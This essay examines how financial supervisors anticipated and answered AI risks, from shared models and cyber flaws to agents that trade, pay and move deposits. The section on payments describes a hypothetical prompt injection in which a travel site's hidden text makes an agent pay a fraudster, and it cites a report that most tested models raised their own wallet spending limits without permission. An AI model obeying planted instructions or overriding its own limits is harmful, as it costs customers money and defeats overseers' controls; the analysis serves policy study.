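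The survey showed the largest gap on the risk the FSB had been warning about longest, that firms' models would react alike. Only a few authorities asked about this risk, and they had firms rank it against other dangers. A firm usually doesn't know which models its competitors use, so its ranking is little more than an opinion.

The authorities that the FSB interviewed wanted to keep their rules technology-neutral, meaning the rules apply to a risk whatever causes it. This has advantages, since a working limit on a firm's total financial exposure would stop a faulty AI trader just as it would have stopped Knight Capital's forgotten program in 2012. But data collected under neutral rules tends not to identify the technology involved, and some authorities told the FSB that they had trouble separating AI's part in a problem from other causes.

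### What the British surveys measured

The Bank of England and the FCA have the longest series of surveys on AI in finance that the FSB describes. They ran the first in 2019 and the second in 2022. The Bank of England published the third and fourth, both titled *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in 2024 and 2026.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 106 | 71 | 118 | About 100 |
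| Already using AI | About two-thirds | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Planning to start within three years | – | 14% | 10% | – |
| Uses of AI that came from outside suppliers | – | 17% | 33% | 53% of the most important systems |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | – | Somewhat above 73% | 73% | 79%, including other computing |

The 86% figure comes from Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, and the 53% figure from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The remaining 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

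British firms surely did not give up AI between 2019 and 2022, despite the apparent drop. A smaller and different group of firms answered the 2022 survey. The surveys are also voluntary, as *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, noted while the fourth was open. A change of a few percentage points from one survey to the next may therefore not reflect a real change in AI use.

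Firms have adopted AI faster than they expected. In 2022, 58% used it and another 14% planned to within three years, which implied 72% by 2025, but the share had already reached 75% in 2024. Firms' plans in 2024 implied 85% by 2027, and the share was 86% by the summer of 2026. Some of the difference may arise because keen users are more willing to fill in a survey about AI.

The growing role of suppliers is probably the most important finding. Their 33% share in 2024 covered all uses of AI, while their 53% share in 2026 covers only the uses that firms consider most important, so the two are not directly comparable. But the Bank of England also reported that in 2024 firms rated 16% of all uses as highly important, and the same percentage of those from suppliers. Suppliers must therefore have provided about a third of the highly important uses as well. On that basis, their share of the most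 important uses rose from about a third to more than half in two years, which the FSB said in 2017 might happen.

Firms do not understand their AI systems very well. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because so much of it came from outside suppliers. In 2026, only 24% said they understood their suppliers' systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. The same survey found that 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

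These data are good by the standards of earlier shocks. In 2010 the SEC had taken its estimate of high-frequency trading from newspapers. The main weakness is the two-year gap between surveys. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, cited research on the length of software task that the latest AI models can complete. She said this length was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Between one survey and the next, it would grow about elevenfold at the 2019 pace and 64-fold at the 2024 pace.

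### Gary Gensler and the shared model

In November 2020 Gary Gensler, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* with Lily Bailey. They argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, could make financial firms more uniform and more connected. Models that learn from similar data tend to make similar predictions, and few firms can afford to build their own. Gensler and Bailey also argued that rules written for older technology would probably not be enough.

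Suppose that 50 funds each own £1 billion of shares, and that each fund's model wrongly tells it to sell everything on one trading day in a hundred. If the models are unrelated, five or more funds will sell on the same day only about once in 27 years, and the market can absorb the smaller sales. If all 50 funds rent the same model, they will sell a combined £50 billion two or three times a year. In both cases, the funds sell an average of £0.5 billion a day and each makes the same number of mistakes, so an examiner who visited them one at a time would find no difference.

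Gensler became chairman of the SEC in April 2021, which put him in a position to act. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that a crisis caused by AI was "nearly unavoidable" within a decade unless supervisors stepped in. He predicted that investigators would later find that too many firms had relied on one model or one source of data. He also thought the problem was hard for supervisors to solve because most of their rules deal with one institution at a time.

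The rule that the SEC had proposed that July covered brokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict or steer what customers do, such as an app that nudges people to trade more often because the broker earns money from each trade. Firms would have had to remove any conflict of interest that put their own interests ahead of the customer's. This is a reasonable goal, but 50 funds without such conflicts could still rent the same model. The industry objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it might include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, after Gensler left.

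The best-known American warning about AI in finance never led to a proposal that would have addressed the risk. Gensler's claim to have been first is also weaker than it looks, because the FSB had described the same mechanism three years before the 2020 paper, and Gensler held no public office when that paper came out.

### Barr's scenarios and the Treasury Committee's complaint

In February 2025, ten days before he gave up his post as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr described two hypothetical futures in *Artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2025). In one, AI gradually makes people more productive in their existing jobs, and in the other it transforms the economy. Barr noted that firms were already exploring AI agents, and thought that widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding and larger price swings. Scenarios like these help officials consider a wide range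 of outcomes, but don't commit anyone to a forecast or a rule.

British politicians were less patient. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted three things:

- stress tests designed specifically for AI
- practical guidance from the FCA, by the end of 2026, on how consumer protection rules apply to AI
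- use of the critical third parties regime, which lets the Treasury bring important technology suppliers under direct supervision

The last of these is a fair test of whether officials were waiting, because the regime's rules had been in force for a year and the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. The European Union had designated 19 under a similar law two months earlier.

The FCA argued that its existing rules already covered AI, so new ones would add costs without closing a gap.

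The Bank set out its AI work in a letter to the committee on 1 April. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* describes similar plans in the Bank's reply to a 28 January request for a published plan on safe innovation with AI. The Bank would make AI a priority in its discussions with firms in 2026, repeat its survey, publish a report from a group of outside experts, and coordinate with supervisors elsewhere. These measures would help officials notice problems but would not directly limit harm. In July, after the MPs' criticism, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026).

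The Bank published a separate survey on threats to the financial system on the same day as its letter. The survey showed a significant rise in the number of firms that saw AI as the risk most likely to occur and the hardest to manage (Davidson, 2026, *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*).

### The surprise of spring 2026

That spring the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, reported what it called a step change in the ability of AI agents to carry out cyber tasks. The models it tested included Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. Models had become much better at finding weaknesses in software and combining several into one attack. "We were surprised this Spring", Breeden told a conference of central bankers on 30 June, adding that they should prepare for more surprises.

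Software companies can use the same ability to find and repair their own mistakes before anyone exploits them, but criminals can use it to find mistakes that nobody has repaired. Publishing a repair also carries a risk, because an attacker can study it to work out what was wrong and then attack anyone who has not yet installed it.

Installing repairs quickly is difficult. Suppose a bank can test and install 200 repairs a month, and its suppliers normally send 150. If AI helps the suppliers find many more flaws and they start sending 400, the bank will have 1,200 known weaknesses unfixed after six months. It could keep up by skipping the tests, but if one untested repair in 400 causes an outage, it will have about one a month. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world.

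#### What earlier documents had said

Officials had foreseen the general danger. The FSB named cyber-attacks as one of its four main concerns in November 2024, about seventeen months before the surprise. It cited research in which language models had hacked websites without human help, and it expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short run because attackers do not have to be careful. A week later the Bank of England reported that British firms rated cybersecurity the greatest systemic risk from AI, both at the time and three years ahead. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee listed AI's effect on cyber-attacks among the matters it would watch.

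In a survey that the FSB cited, however, most cybersecurity experts at central banks thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks in their field.

The FSB missed both the speed and the form of the problem. Its 2024 list was mostly about more convincing impersonation, faster writing of malicious software, unskilled people becoming able to mount attacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves. It did not describe AI finding weaknesses in ordinary software faster than firms could repair them, which was what worried Breeden most in June 2026. The forecast about attackers is harder to judge, because Breeden spoke of maintaining the defenders' advantage, which implies that they still had one.

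Supervisors had underestimated speed before, with electronic trading in 2005 and the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

The monitoring that the FSB surveyed in 2025 would not have helped much, because authorities mainly asked how regulated firms were using AI and counted attacks that had already happened. The change in 2026 came from AI developers, and the danger came from criminals and hostile states, none of whom report to financial supervisors. Supervisors had also misjudged where the danger that crypto-assets posed to banks would come from. The best early evidence on AI and cyber risk came from a body outside finance, the AI Security Institute, which tests the models directly. Breeden now wants central banks to draw on that work.

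### How fast the authorities moved

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | Joint statement with practical steps for firms |
| 17 June | G7 leaders | Asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI, and their cyber expert group to share more information |
| Late June | Cyber agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months" |
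| 30 June | Breeden | Raised the idea of new requirements for firms to recover from attacks |
| 7 July | Bank's Financial Policy Committee | Date set for its updated assessment of AI |

This was quick compared with earlier shocks. British authorities could tell firms what to do within the same season, without a new law, because banks already had a duty to manage cyber risk and the Bank and its G7 counterparts had worked on the subject for more than a decade. A new rule would have taken much longer. After Knight Capital's breakdown in 2012, the SEC took 27 months to adopt standards for exchanges' computers.

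Supervisors have little time to respond. Breeden said that AI models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the best private ones, and that people can get around their safeguards. If so, the abilities that surprised officials in the spring could be available to almost anyone by around the end of 2026.

Guidance also has limits. The May statement urged firms to do well what they already had to do, and Breeden admitted that this gave "only limited comfort". Software suppliers must also repair their products quickly. So must energy and telecoms companies, which financial supervisors do not oversee, because even a bank with perfect defences cannot operate without electricity.

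For this reason, much of Breeden's speech was about recovery after an attack. Breeden wanted authorities to treat several firms failing at once as more likely than before, and to improve the stress tests that measure the effects. Breeden also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild a damaged core system from scratch. Another idea was for one bank to take over another's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do since 2022. These were questions, like those the SEC asked about high-frequency trading in January 2010, and their value will depend on whether rules follow. They do bring the Bank closer to the stress tests the Treasury Committee had asked for five months earlier.

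By November the Bank and the FCA were treating cybersecurity, dependence on suppliers and links between automated systems as connected risks, according to 凤凰网. When one supplier provides a program to many firms, a weakness in the program or a faulty fix affects all of them.

### The five questions

| Question | Many firms relying on the same models | Dependence on a few AI suppliers | AI that finds software flaws |
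|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes, by 2017 | Yes, by 2017 | Yes, by 2024 |
| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Yes, in November 2017 | Yes, in November 2017 | Partly, in November 2024; not the speed or the flood of repairs |
| Did they have data to watch it? | Hardly any | Some, from voluntary surveys | On past attacks; the AI Security Institute tested the models |
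| Did they act before the harm? | No; the SEC's proposal dealt with conflicts of interest | In the European Union; Britain had not used its powers by January 2026 | Yes, with guidance in May 2026 |
| Would the action have limited it? | No | Too early to tell | Probably somewhat, if firms and suppliers make repairs in time |
| Lead time | Nine years so far, with no crisis yet | Nine years so far, with no crisis yet | About seventeen months to the jump in ability; no crisis yet |

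The FSB's nine-year-old warning does not yet show foresight, because the trouble it described has not happened and the FSB never said when it expected it. Gensler did give a timeframe in 2023. His forecast will have been a false alarm if no crisis that investigators can trace to a shared model or data source has happened by about 2033.

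## AI agents that trade, pay and move deposits

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can make payments through a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Muse overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in the United States. Shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days because investors thought Muse might help people find cheaper alternatives to their banks, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would limit agents' access to customers' accounts to keep out "rogue agents", which might number in the thousands. Bank of America and Citigroup also restricted agents that month.

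The banks had a commercial motive as well as a safety one, because an agent that compares interest rates could lead customers to move the cheap deposits that fund the banks' lending.

### How far agents are in use

The 2026 British survey found that financial firms commonly use agents but give them little freedom. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that traders did not yet widely let generative AI trade on its own (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)). Major banks increasingly use agents in fraud detection and payment processing (The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026)).

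Customers' own agents are harder to count. In June Breeden said that shoppers mainly used agents for recommendations and then paid for things themselves. But that month American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reported that Robinhood, a share-trading app, had already launched agentic trading. Muse followed in September. By November agents had made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the crypto exchange Coinbase, according to *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026). Their total value is probably much less impressive, because software can buy things that cost a fraction of a cent.

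Agents that move savings seem to be the least developed. *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits*, by Curinos, a consultancy that advises banks, cites reports that at least one very large American bank is testing an agent that automatically moves customers' money to better-paying options.

The British survey asks firms about their own agents, so it would miss a customer's agent that logs in with the customer's password, and the bank might not detect that agent either.

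### Agents that react alike

In his November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) returned to a danger the FSB had described in 2017: firms relying on the same models could all react the same way. He also warned that false information planted for those models to read could disrupt a whole market.

Suppose that 100 firms each trade the same amount after a piece of bad news. When they judge the news separately, 55 sell and 45 buy, so the market has to absorb the net sales of ten firms. Now suppose that 60 of the firms use agents built on the same model, and those agents all sell. If the other 40 firms divide as before, with 22 selling and 18 buying, the market has to absorb the net sales of 64 firms.

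1. In total 82 firms sell and 18 buy, so the market has to absorb the sales of 64 firms instead of ten.
2. The price drops much further than the news alone would have moved it.
3. The agents read the drop as fresh evidence that something is wrong, and some of them sell again.
4. People who might have bought see a fall they cannot explain and wait.

Steps 3 and 4 closely resemble the cascade theory of the 1987 crash. But the portfolio insurers followed a formula, so other traders could estimate how much they would sell. Nobody, not even the firm that owns an AI agent, can calculate in advance how it will interpret unusual news.

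Agents could also make markets calmer. The program behind the flash crash of 2010 sold a fixed share of trading volume whatever the price, and a reasonably capable agent with the same order would probably have noticed the price collapsing and slowed down. Firms can also give agents different goals, data and instructions, even if they use the same model. Researchers can test whether those differences are enough to produce different trades.

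### What simulated traders do

The best-known experiment concerns collusion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, others trade at random, some investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets that price. They then replaced the informed traders with programs that learn by trial and error which orders earn the most.

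A hypothetical example shows what such programs could gain by holding back. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $102, and the price rises by 75 cents for every 100 shares they buy between them.

| Orders | Price they pay | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 100 | $101.50 | $50 |
| Both buy 60 | $100.90 | $66 |
| One buys 100, the other 60 | $101.20 | $80 for the larger buyer, $48 for the smaller |

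The two traders earn the most in total if both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more, so competition should push them to 100 shares each. In the experiment, the programs learned to hold back and earned more than competing traders would, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two separate reasons why the programs held back. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, a program could detect from the price that another had bought too much. The programs learned to punish this by trading aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trading was heavy, they could not detect cheating, but they still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck, it tended to abandon that strategy for good, before trying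 it often enough to learn that it was usually profitable. Since all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

This harms other investors. In the example, the price stops at $100.90 instead of $101.50, so they learn less from it about what the share is worth. Supervisors would also struggle to prosecute, because the usual evidence of a cartel is an agreement, and here there is none.

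In February 2025 Barr voiced a fear that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation and so fuel bubbles and crashes (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2025, *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*). The experiment supports the part about coordinated manipulation, but not the part about bubbles and crashes. The programs learned to trade too little on good information, which is nearly the opposite of a rush to buy or sell. They were also much simpler than today's language models, and they faced no newcomers who could profit by trading against them. I would treat the result as proof that collusion without communication can happen, but as weak evidence of how often it does.

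The Bank of England, the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are now also testing herding among agents based on language models. Their Project Logos puts these agents into a simulated financial market. Breeden said in June that the project aims to find which features of an agent's design could cause herding, but gave no results. The same method could test remedies, such as giving agents goals that include keeping the market orderly.

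In the Bank's 2023 exercise with 50 firms, people described what they would do in a crisis. Researchers can instead put an agent through the same crisis a thousand times, changing one setting each time, which is a real advantage. But the results will apply to real markets only if firms set up their agents much as the researchers do, and supervisors have hardly any data on how firms set them up.

### Payments without valid consent

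Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a holiday for under £2,000 and gives it the login for a bank account.

1. The agent logs in from the customer's own phone with the right password, so the bank's checks see nothing odd.
2. It pays £900 for flights and £900 for a hotel.
3. A fraudster has hidden an instruction in the text of a travel site, telling any agent that reads it to pay a £600 deposit to another account. The agent obeys.
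4. The customer complains. The total is £2,400, but each payment looks ordinary, and the bank acted on a valid login.

The customer agreed to a holiday but not to the third payment. It is unclear whether the customer, the bank, the AI company or nobody should be liable for the loss. Breeden said the open questions are how users give secure consent, especially to several transactions at once, and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent payments. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

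Barr reported in November that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify the agents' identity, whether the customer had consented, or whether the action matched the customer's instructions. Barr did not name the banks or say how many cases they had found, and he described attempts rather than losses. Still, it is unusual for a supervisor to report such cases this early.

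Barr's proposed safeguards include strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what an agent can do. But consent for each action may soon stop working as a safeguard. The FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* suggests that people might approve an agent's requests as casually as they accept cookies on websites. Someone whose agent asks 30 times a week will probably approve all 30 requests, and the bank's record of consent will be little evidence that they considered any of them.

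Technical limits work better if the agent cannot change them. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models managed to raise their own spending limits on wallets from Circle, the stablecoin issuer, without a person's permission. Charles does not explain how the test worked, so the figure is uncertain. Knight Capital also had a limit that did not stop anything.

The closest precedent is the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which made brokers responsible for the orders their customers sent straight to exchanges. Banks could have the same responsibility for agents, but brokers knew which customers had direct access, while a bank may not know when an agent is acting.

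### Agents that move deposits

The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* described this danger in March 2024, well before the technology existed. It explained that AI could enable tools that instantly move deposits between banks according to criteria the customer sets, such as interest rates or how safe a bank seems. It added that identity checks might not stop such a tool from opening new accounts once the customer had uploaded documents and authorized it.

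On 16 November 2026, Barr warned of "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for a bank to raise cash in its usual ways or for supervisors to step in. Customers once had to make transfers themselves, but agents could detect a better rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once.

The speed of withdrawals alone can decide whether a bank survives. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion in cash, and can borrow another £500 million an hour against its bonds. Customers decide to withdraw £3 billion. If they do it over three working days of eight hours, the bank loses £125 million an hour and can easily borrow enough to keep up. If their AI agents try to withdraw the same £3 billion in ten minutes, the cash runs out in about five minutes and the bank ends up about £1.4 billion short.

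A slower outflow of deposits could also hurt the bank. If it pays 0.5% on deposits while rivals pay 3.5%, agents have a reason to move money every day, even without a panic. Replacing £2 billion of lost deposits at 3.5% would cost the bank an extra £60 million a year. Customers would gain from this, and supervisors should not treat it as a harm in itself. But it would weaken banks that rely on inattentive customers.

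#### Why such runs may be unlikely

Some experts doubt that any of this will happen soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia.

AI agents face several obstacles to moving deposits. An agent needs access to the old account, which the largest American banks are now refusing to give. It also needs somewhere to send the money, and banks can cap or delay large transfers. Many people also leave savings at very low rates for years, and in most countries insurance covers balances of ordinary size, so those depositors have little reason to run. Agents might even make runs less likely. An American with $1 million at one bank has $750,000 uninsured, but an agent could divide the money equally among four banks so that all of it is insured.

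The argument from inertia is weaker than the one from hurdles, because it applies to people who have to do the work themselves. Someone who would never compare 20 savings accounts might well tell an assistant to do it once and then forget. In *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, Vigna (2026) discusses a prediction by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that agents will push people into better-paying savings, which Vigna thinks may be slightly premature. Curinos adds that making it easier to search and switch can change how banks compete, even before agents act alone.

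The hurdles may also come down, because banks have a reason to remove them. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Plans to Beat AI Disruptors at Their Own Game* (2026) reports that banks are expected to respond to AI tools that move cash by relying on their customer relationships and offering the same service. If several large banks do so, blocking outside agents will no longer keep deposits in place.

The doubters are probably right about households over the next year or so. They are less convincing about companies with large uninsured balances, whose finance staff already have a reason to watch their banks closely. Depositors like these ran on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 without the help of AI agents.

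#### Simulated depositors

Two research projects have used language models to simulate depositors. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) models banks that pay withdrawals from cash first, then sell assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals at a time. The depositors differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much they trust other people's opinions over a bank's figures. They communicate through a network modelled on Twitter activity in March 2023, and a language model decides whether each one withdraws or stays.

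*Bank Run, Interrupted*, a Stanford working paper, tests which messages from a bank keep simulated people from withdrawing their money after they see a viral post that spreads panic. The researcher checks the simulated answers against those of real people and feeds them into a model of contagion.

Both projects use language models to imitate people, so they offer only indirect evidence about agents. A reassuring message might calm a worried customer but have no effect on an agent instructed to withdraw deposits when a bank's share price falls by 10%. Supervisors would learn more by repeating the experiments with agents that have a customer's instructions and permission to act, instead of models that imitate people.

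### What supervisors have proposed

#### The FCA's horizon scan and the Mills Review

The FCA's June scan was the first it had made public. Its three scenarios cover personal AI assistants, crime that uses AI, and financial systems built from programmable money. The FCA described them as plausible combinations of technologies, not predictions.

The scenario on assistants, which looks towards 2030, is the most useful. It describes a "proxy economy", in which firms compete to win over people's agents instead of their attention, and sets out three stages of delegation:

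- the agent explains and compares products, and the customer decides
- the agent recommends an action, and the customer usually clicks to accept
- the agent acts within limits, and the customer gets a summary now and then

The FCA's researchers also named risks specific enough for an examiner to look for. A firm that funds an agent might bias the agent's recommendations. Sellers might design products to pass an agent's filters while meeting only the letter of the disclosure rules. A flaw in a widely used agent could push a market in one direction, much as in a flash crash.

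The scan projected that the third stage would arrive gradually. Muse, which can already make payments, appeared about three months after the scan. This does not make the scan wrong, because buying goods is a much more limited task than managing somebody's savings, but the first steps came sooner than a reader might have expected from a scenario about 2030.

In January 2026 the FCA also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to review how AI could change retail finance in the long run. It published the Mills Review in July. The review covered how AI might develop, how it could affect firms and customers, and how regulators might have to adapt. Its focus on retail finance makes it much more relevant to payments and deposits than to trading.

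#### The FSB's 12 sound practices

On 10 June the FSB (2026) published 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Four concern the whole organisation, six concern the stages of choosing and running an AI system, and two concern cyber risk and outside suppliers. The practices include clear accountability, control of data, explanations of what a system does, performance checks and human oversight.

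The most difficult problem with agents is oversight. The FSB warned that their risks could "materialise at great speed" and that staff might not notice an agent straying from the firm's intentions, or be able to step in quickly, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. It urged firms to set clear boundaries but accepted that people cannot check every decision, which The Asian Banker describes as a move towards AI monitoring AI. Using AI monitors is realistic, though a monitor built on the same model as the agent might miss the same problems.

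The FSB asked whether the practices struck the right balance between AI in general and newer kinds such as agents. The replies divided along predictable lines:

| Respondent | View |
|---|---|
| Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks | Broadly agrees, but does not want the practices to become prescriptive rules |
| JPMorgan Chase | Strongly agrees, and describes its own controls on agents, including circuit breakers and human override |
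| Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter regulation | Clear and comprehensive, but hard to enforce, because firms can treat them as a menu |
| Stephen T, an individual | Sensible, but too vague for agents; firms should have to test that they can switch them off |

GFMA (2026) and JPMorgan Chase have an interest in flexible guidance, and Better Markets was set up to argue for the opposite. The most practical suggestion came from Stephen T, who pointed out that the FSB had said overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". A firm doesn't know whether it can stop its agent until it has tried, so an examiner could ask for that test on a first visit. A similar test would have shown that Knight's limit was useless.

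The FSB (2026) published responses from about 120 organisations and individuals, including banks, insurers, card companies and many small technology firms. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although trade bodies that responded may have spoken for some of these companies.

The FSB released the final version, still with 12 practices, on 16 October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Four months from draft to final text is fast for an international body. But the FSB had said in June that the practices did not set a standard and that it had not designed them for the risks from the most advanced models, although some would help with those risks.

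#### Market-wide kill switches

Breeden raised the idea of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared them to circuit breakers and to kill switches, which have so far usually shut down a single firm's program.

Halting trading for everyone is simpler, and supervisors have nearly 40 years of experience with it. The sterling episode of 2016 suggests that a halt would have to cover every market where the asset trades, or selling would continue in the markets that stay open.

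A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, so firms would have to label those orders. Supervisors would also have to define "agent" more successfully than they defined high-frequency trading. The effect of using the switch would depend on what the agents were doing at the time.

| | Agents sell | Agents buy | Others sell | Others buy | Shortage of buyers | Shortage with agents off |
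|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cause the fall | £6 billion | £3 billion | £2 billion | £4 billion | £1 billion | None |
| Agents cushion the fall | £3 billion | £5 billion | £5 billion | £2 billion | £1 billion | £3 billion |

In these invented figures, the market looks equally short of buyers in both cases, but using the off switch fixes the shortage in one and makes it three times worse in the other. An official would have only minutes to work out which case it was. In May 2010, many firms switched off their own systems for good reasons, and some shares then traded at a penny.

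### Where the past is a guide and where it is not

| Response in 2026 | Closest earlier case | Where the likeness holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA horizon scan | British study of computer trading, 2012 | Scenarios that help people notice, without a rule | The FCA can write rules itself |
| Mills Review | FCA review of lending platforms, 2016 to 2018 | Same agency, same concern for small customers | It took about six months, not two years |
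| FSB sound practices | SEC's voluntary policy on exchange computers, 1989 | Sensible checks that nobody has to make | The SEC oversaw the exchanges; the FSB oversees no firms |
| Banks' limits on agents | Visa and Mastercard leaving Libra, 2019 | Established firms slowed a newcomer | No supervisor was threatening the banks |
| Kill switch | Circuit breakers after 1987 | A pause gives people time to think | An agent-only switch must identify agents |

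Three features of AI strain all of these comparisons.

A supervisor could license a peer-to-peer platform for the one thing it did, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can plan a holiday and move a pension, and only the second concerns a financial supervisor. The year 2000 problem also affected every industry, and supervisors handled it by making each financial firm prove that its own systems worked. They could do the same for banks' agents, but that would not cover an agent on a customer's phone, and AI has no fixed date by which everyone must be ready.

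The companies that make the models are mostly outside the regulatory perimeter. Supervisors have faced this problem before, for instance with the independent data centres that rented space to fast traders, and with the part of Bankman-Fried's business that no agency was examining. Their position is better now in one respect, because the leading AI developers are large companies with known addresses, and an agent that pays for things needs a bank or a payments company. Facebook needed such partners for Libra, and pressure on them helped to stop it. But models that anyone can download and run look more like bitcoin, because they have no operator for supervisors to contact.

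The third difference is how fast AI models are improving. METR, a research group that tests them, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly software work. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

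The SEC took 27 months after Knight's breakdown to adopt binding standards for exchange computers. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would double 7.5 times in 27 months, growing about 181-fold. Models that could do 27 hours of work when officials started on a rule could do about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, when officials adopted it. If progress slowed to the 2019 rate of one doubling every seven months, the length would grow about 14-fold, to nearly ten weeks of full-time work. Even during a consultation as short as the FSB's, which took four months, the length would more than double at the latest rate.

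Nobody knows whether the trend will last 27 months, and success at software tasks does not translate directly into skill at trading or at emptying bank accounts. A model that can do 181 times as much is also not 181 times as dangerous. The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that a rule describing what agents can do will probably be out of date on the day it takes effect. A rule that limits outcomes, such as a cap on how much an agent may spend in a day, should last longer because it works the same way however capable the agent is, provided the agent cannot change it.

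Earlier technologies also sped up while officials deliberated, as share trading did after 2005, but traders were still doing the same job. An AI agent may gain abilities it lacked when the supervisor last checked, as AI models did with software flaws in the spring of 2026.

Supervisors may gain from the same progress. An interviewee in Banking Dive proposed that industry and open-source groups spend six months to a year building a prototype that would show regulators a bank run in real time, with AI agents writing the first version. The prototype could also cover stablecoins and insurers. Breeden suggested a more ambitious "digital twin" of the financial system, which would simulate how firms affect each other. Neither exists yet. The prototype would be more useful in the short run, because a bank run can be over in ten minutes and a report the next morning comes too late.

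### The five questions

| Question | Agents that react alike | Payments without valid consent | Agents that move deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Yes, for shared models in 2017 and for agents by February 2025 | Yes, by June 2026 | Yes; the IMF did in March 2024 |
| Did they have data to watch it? | Hardly any; the British survey runs every two years | Only what banks choose to report | No; deposit figures do not show which withdrawals agents made |
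| Did they act before the harm? | With non-binding practices and experiments | Banks acted first; Britain plans a consultation | Banks acted first; supervisors have given warnings |
| Would the action have limited it? | Probably not yet | Partly, where a bank can recognise an agent | Partly, for as long as banks keep agents out |
| Lead time so far | About 22 months for agents, nine years for shared models | About five months to the first reported attempts | About 33 months, with no run yet |

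The 33 months' notice about deposits looks long compared with most earlier cases, but it came from the IMF, which does not supervise banks. The 2017 warning about lending platforms had the same weakness, and three years' notice did not help. This time the Federal Reserve, which does supervise banks, has repeated the warning while the harm is still hypothetical. Barr no longer runs the Fed's supervision, so acting on the warning falls to Michelle Bowman, who also chairs the FSB committee behind the 12 practices.
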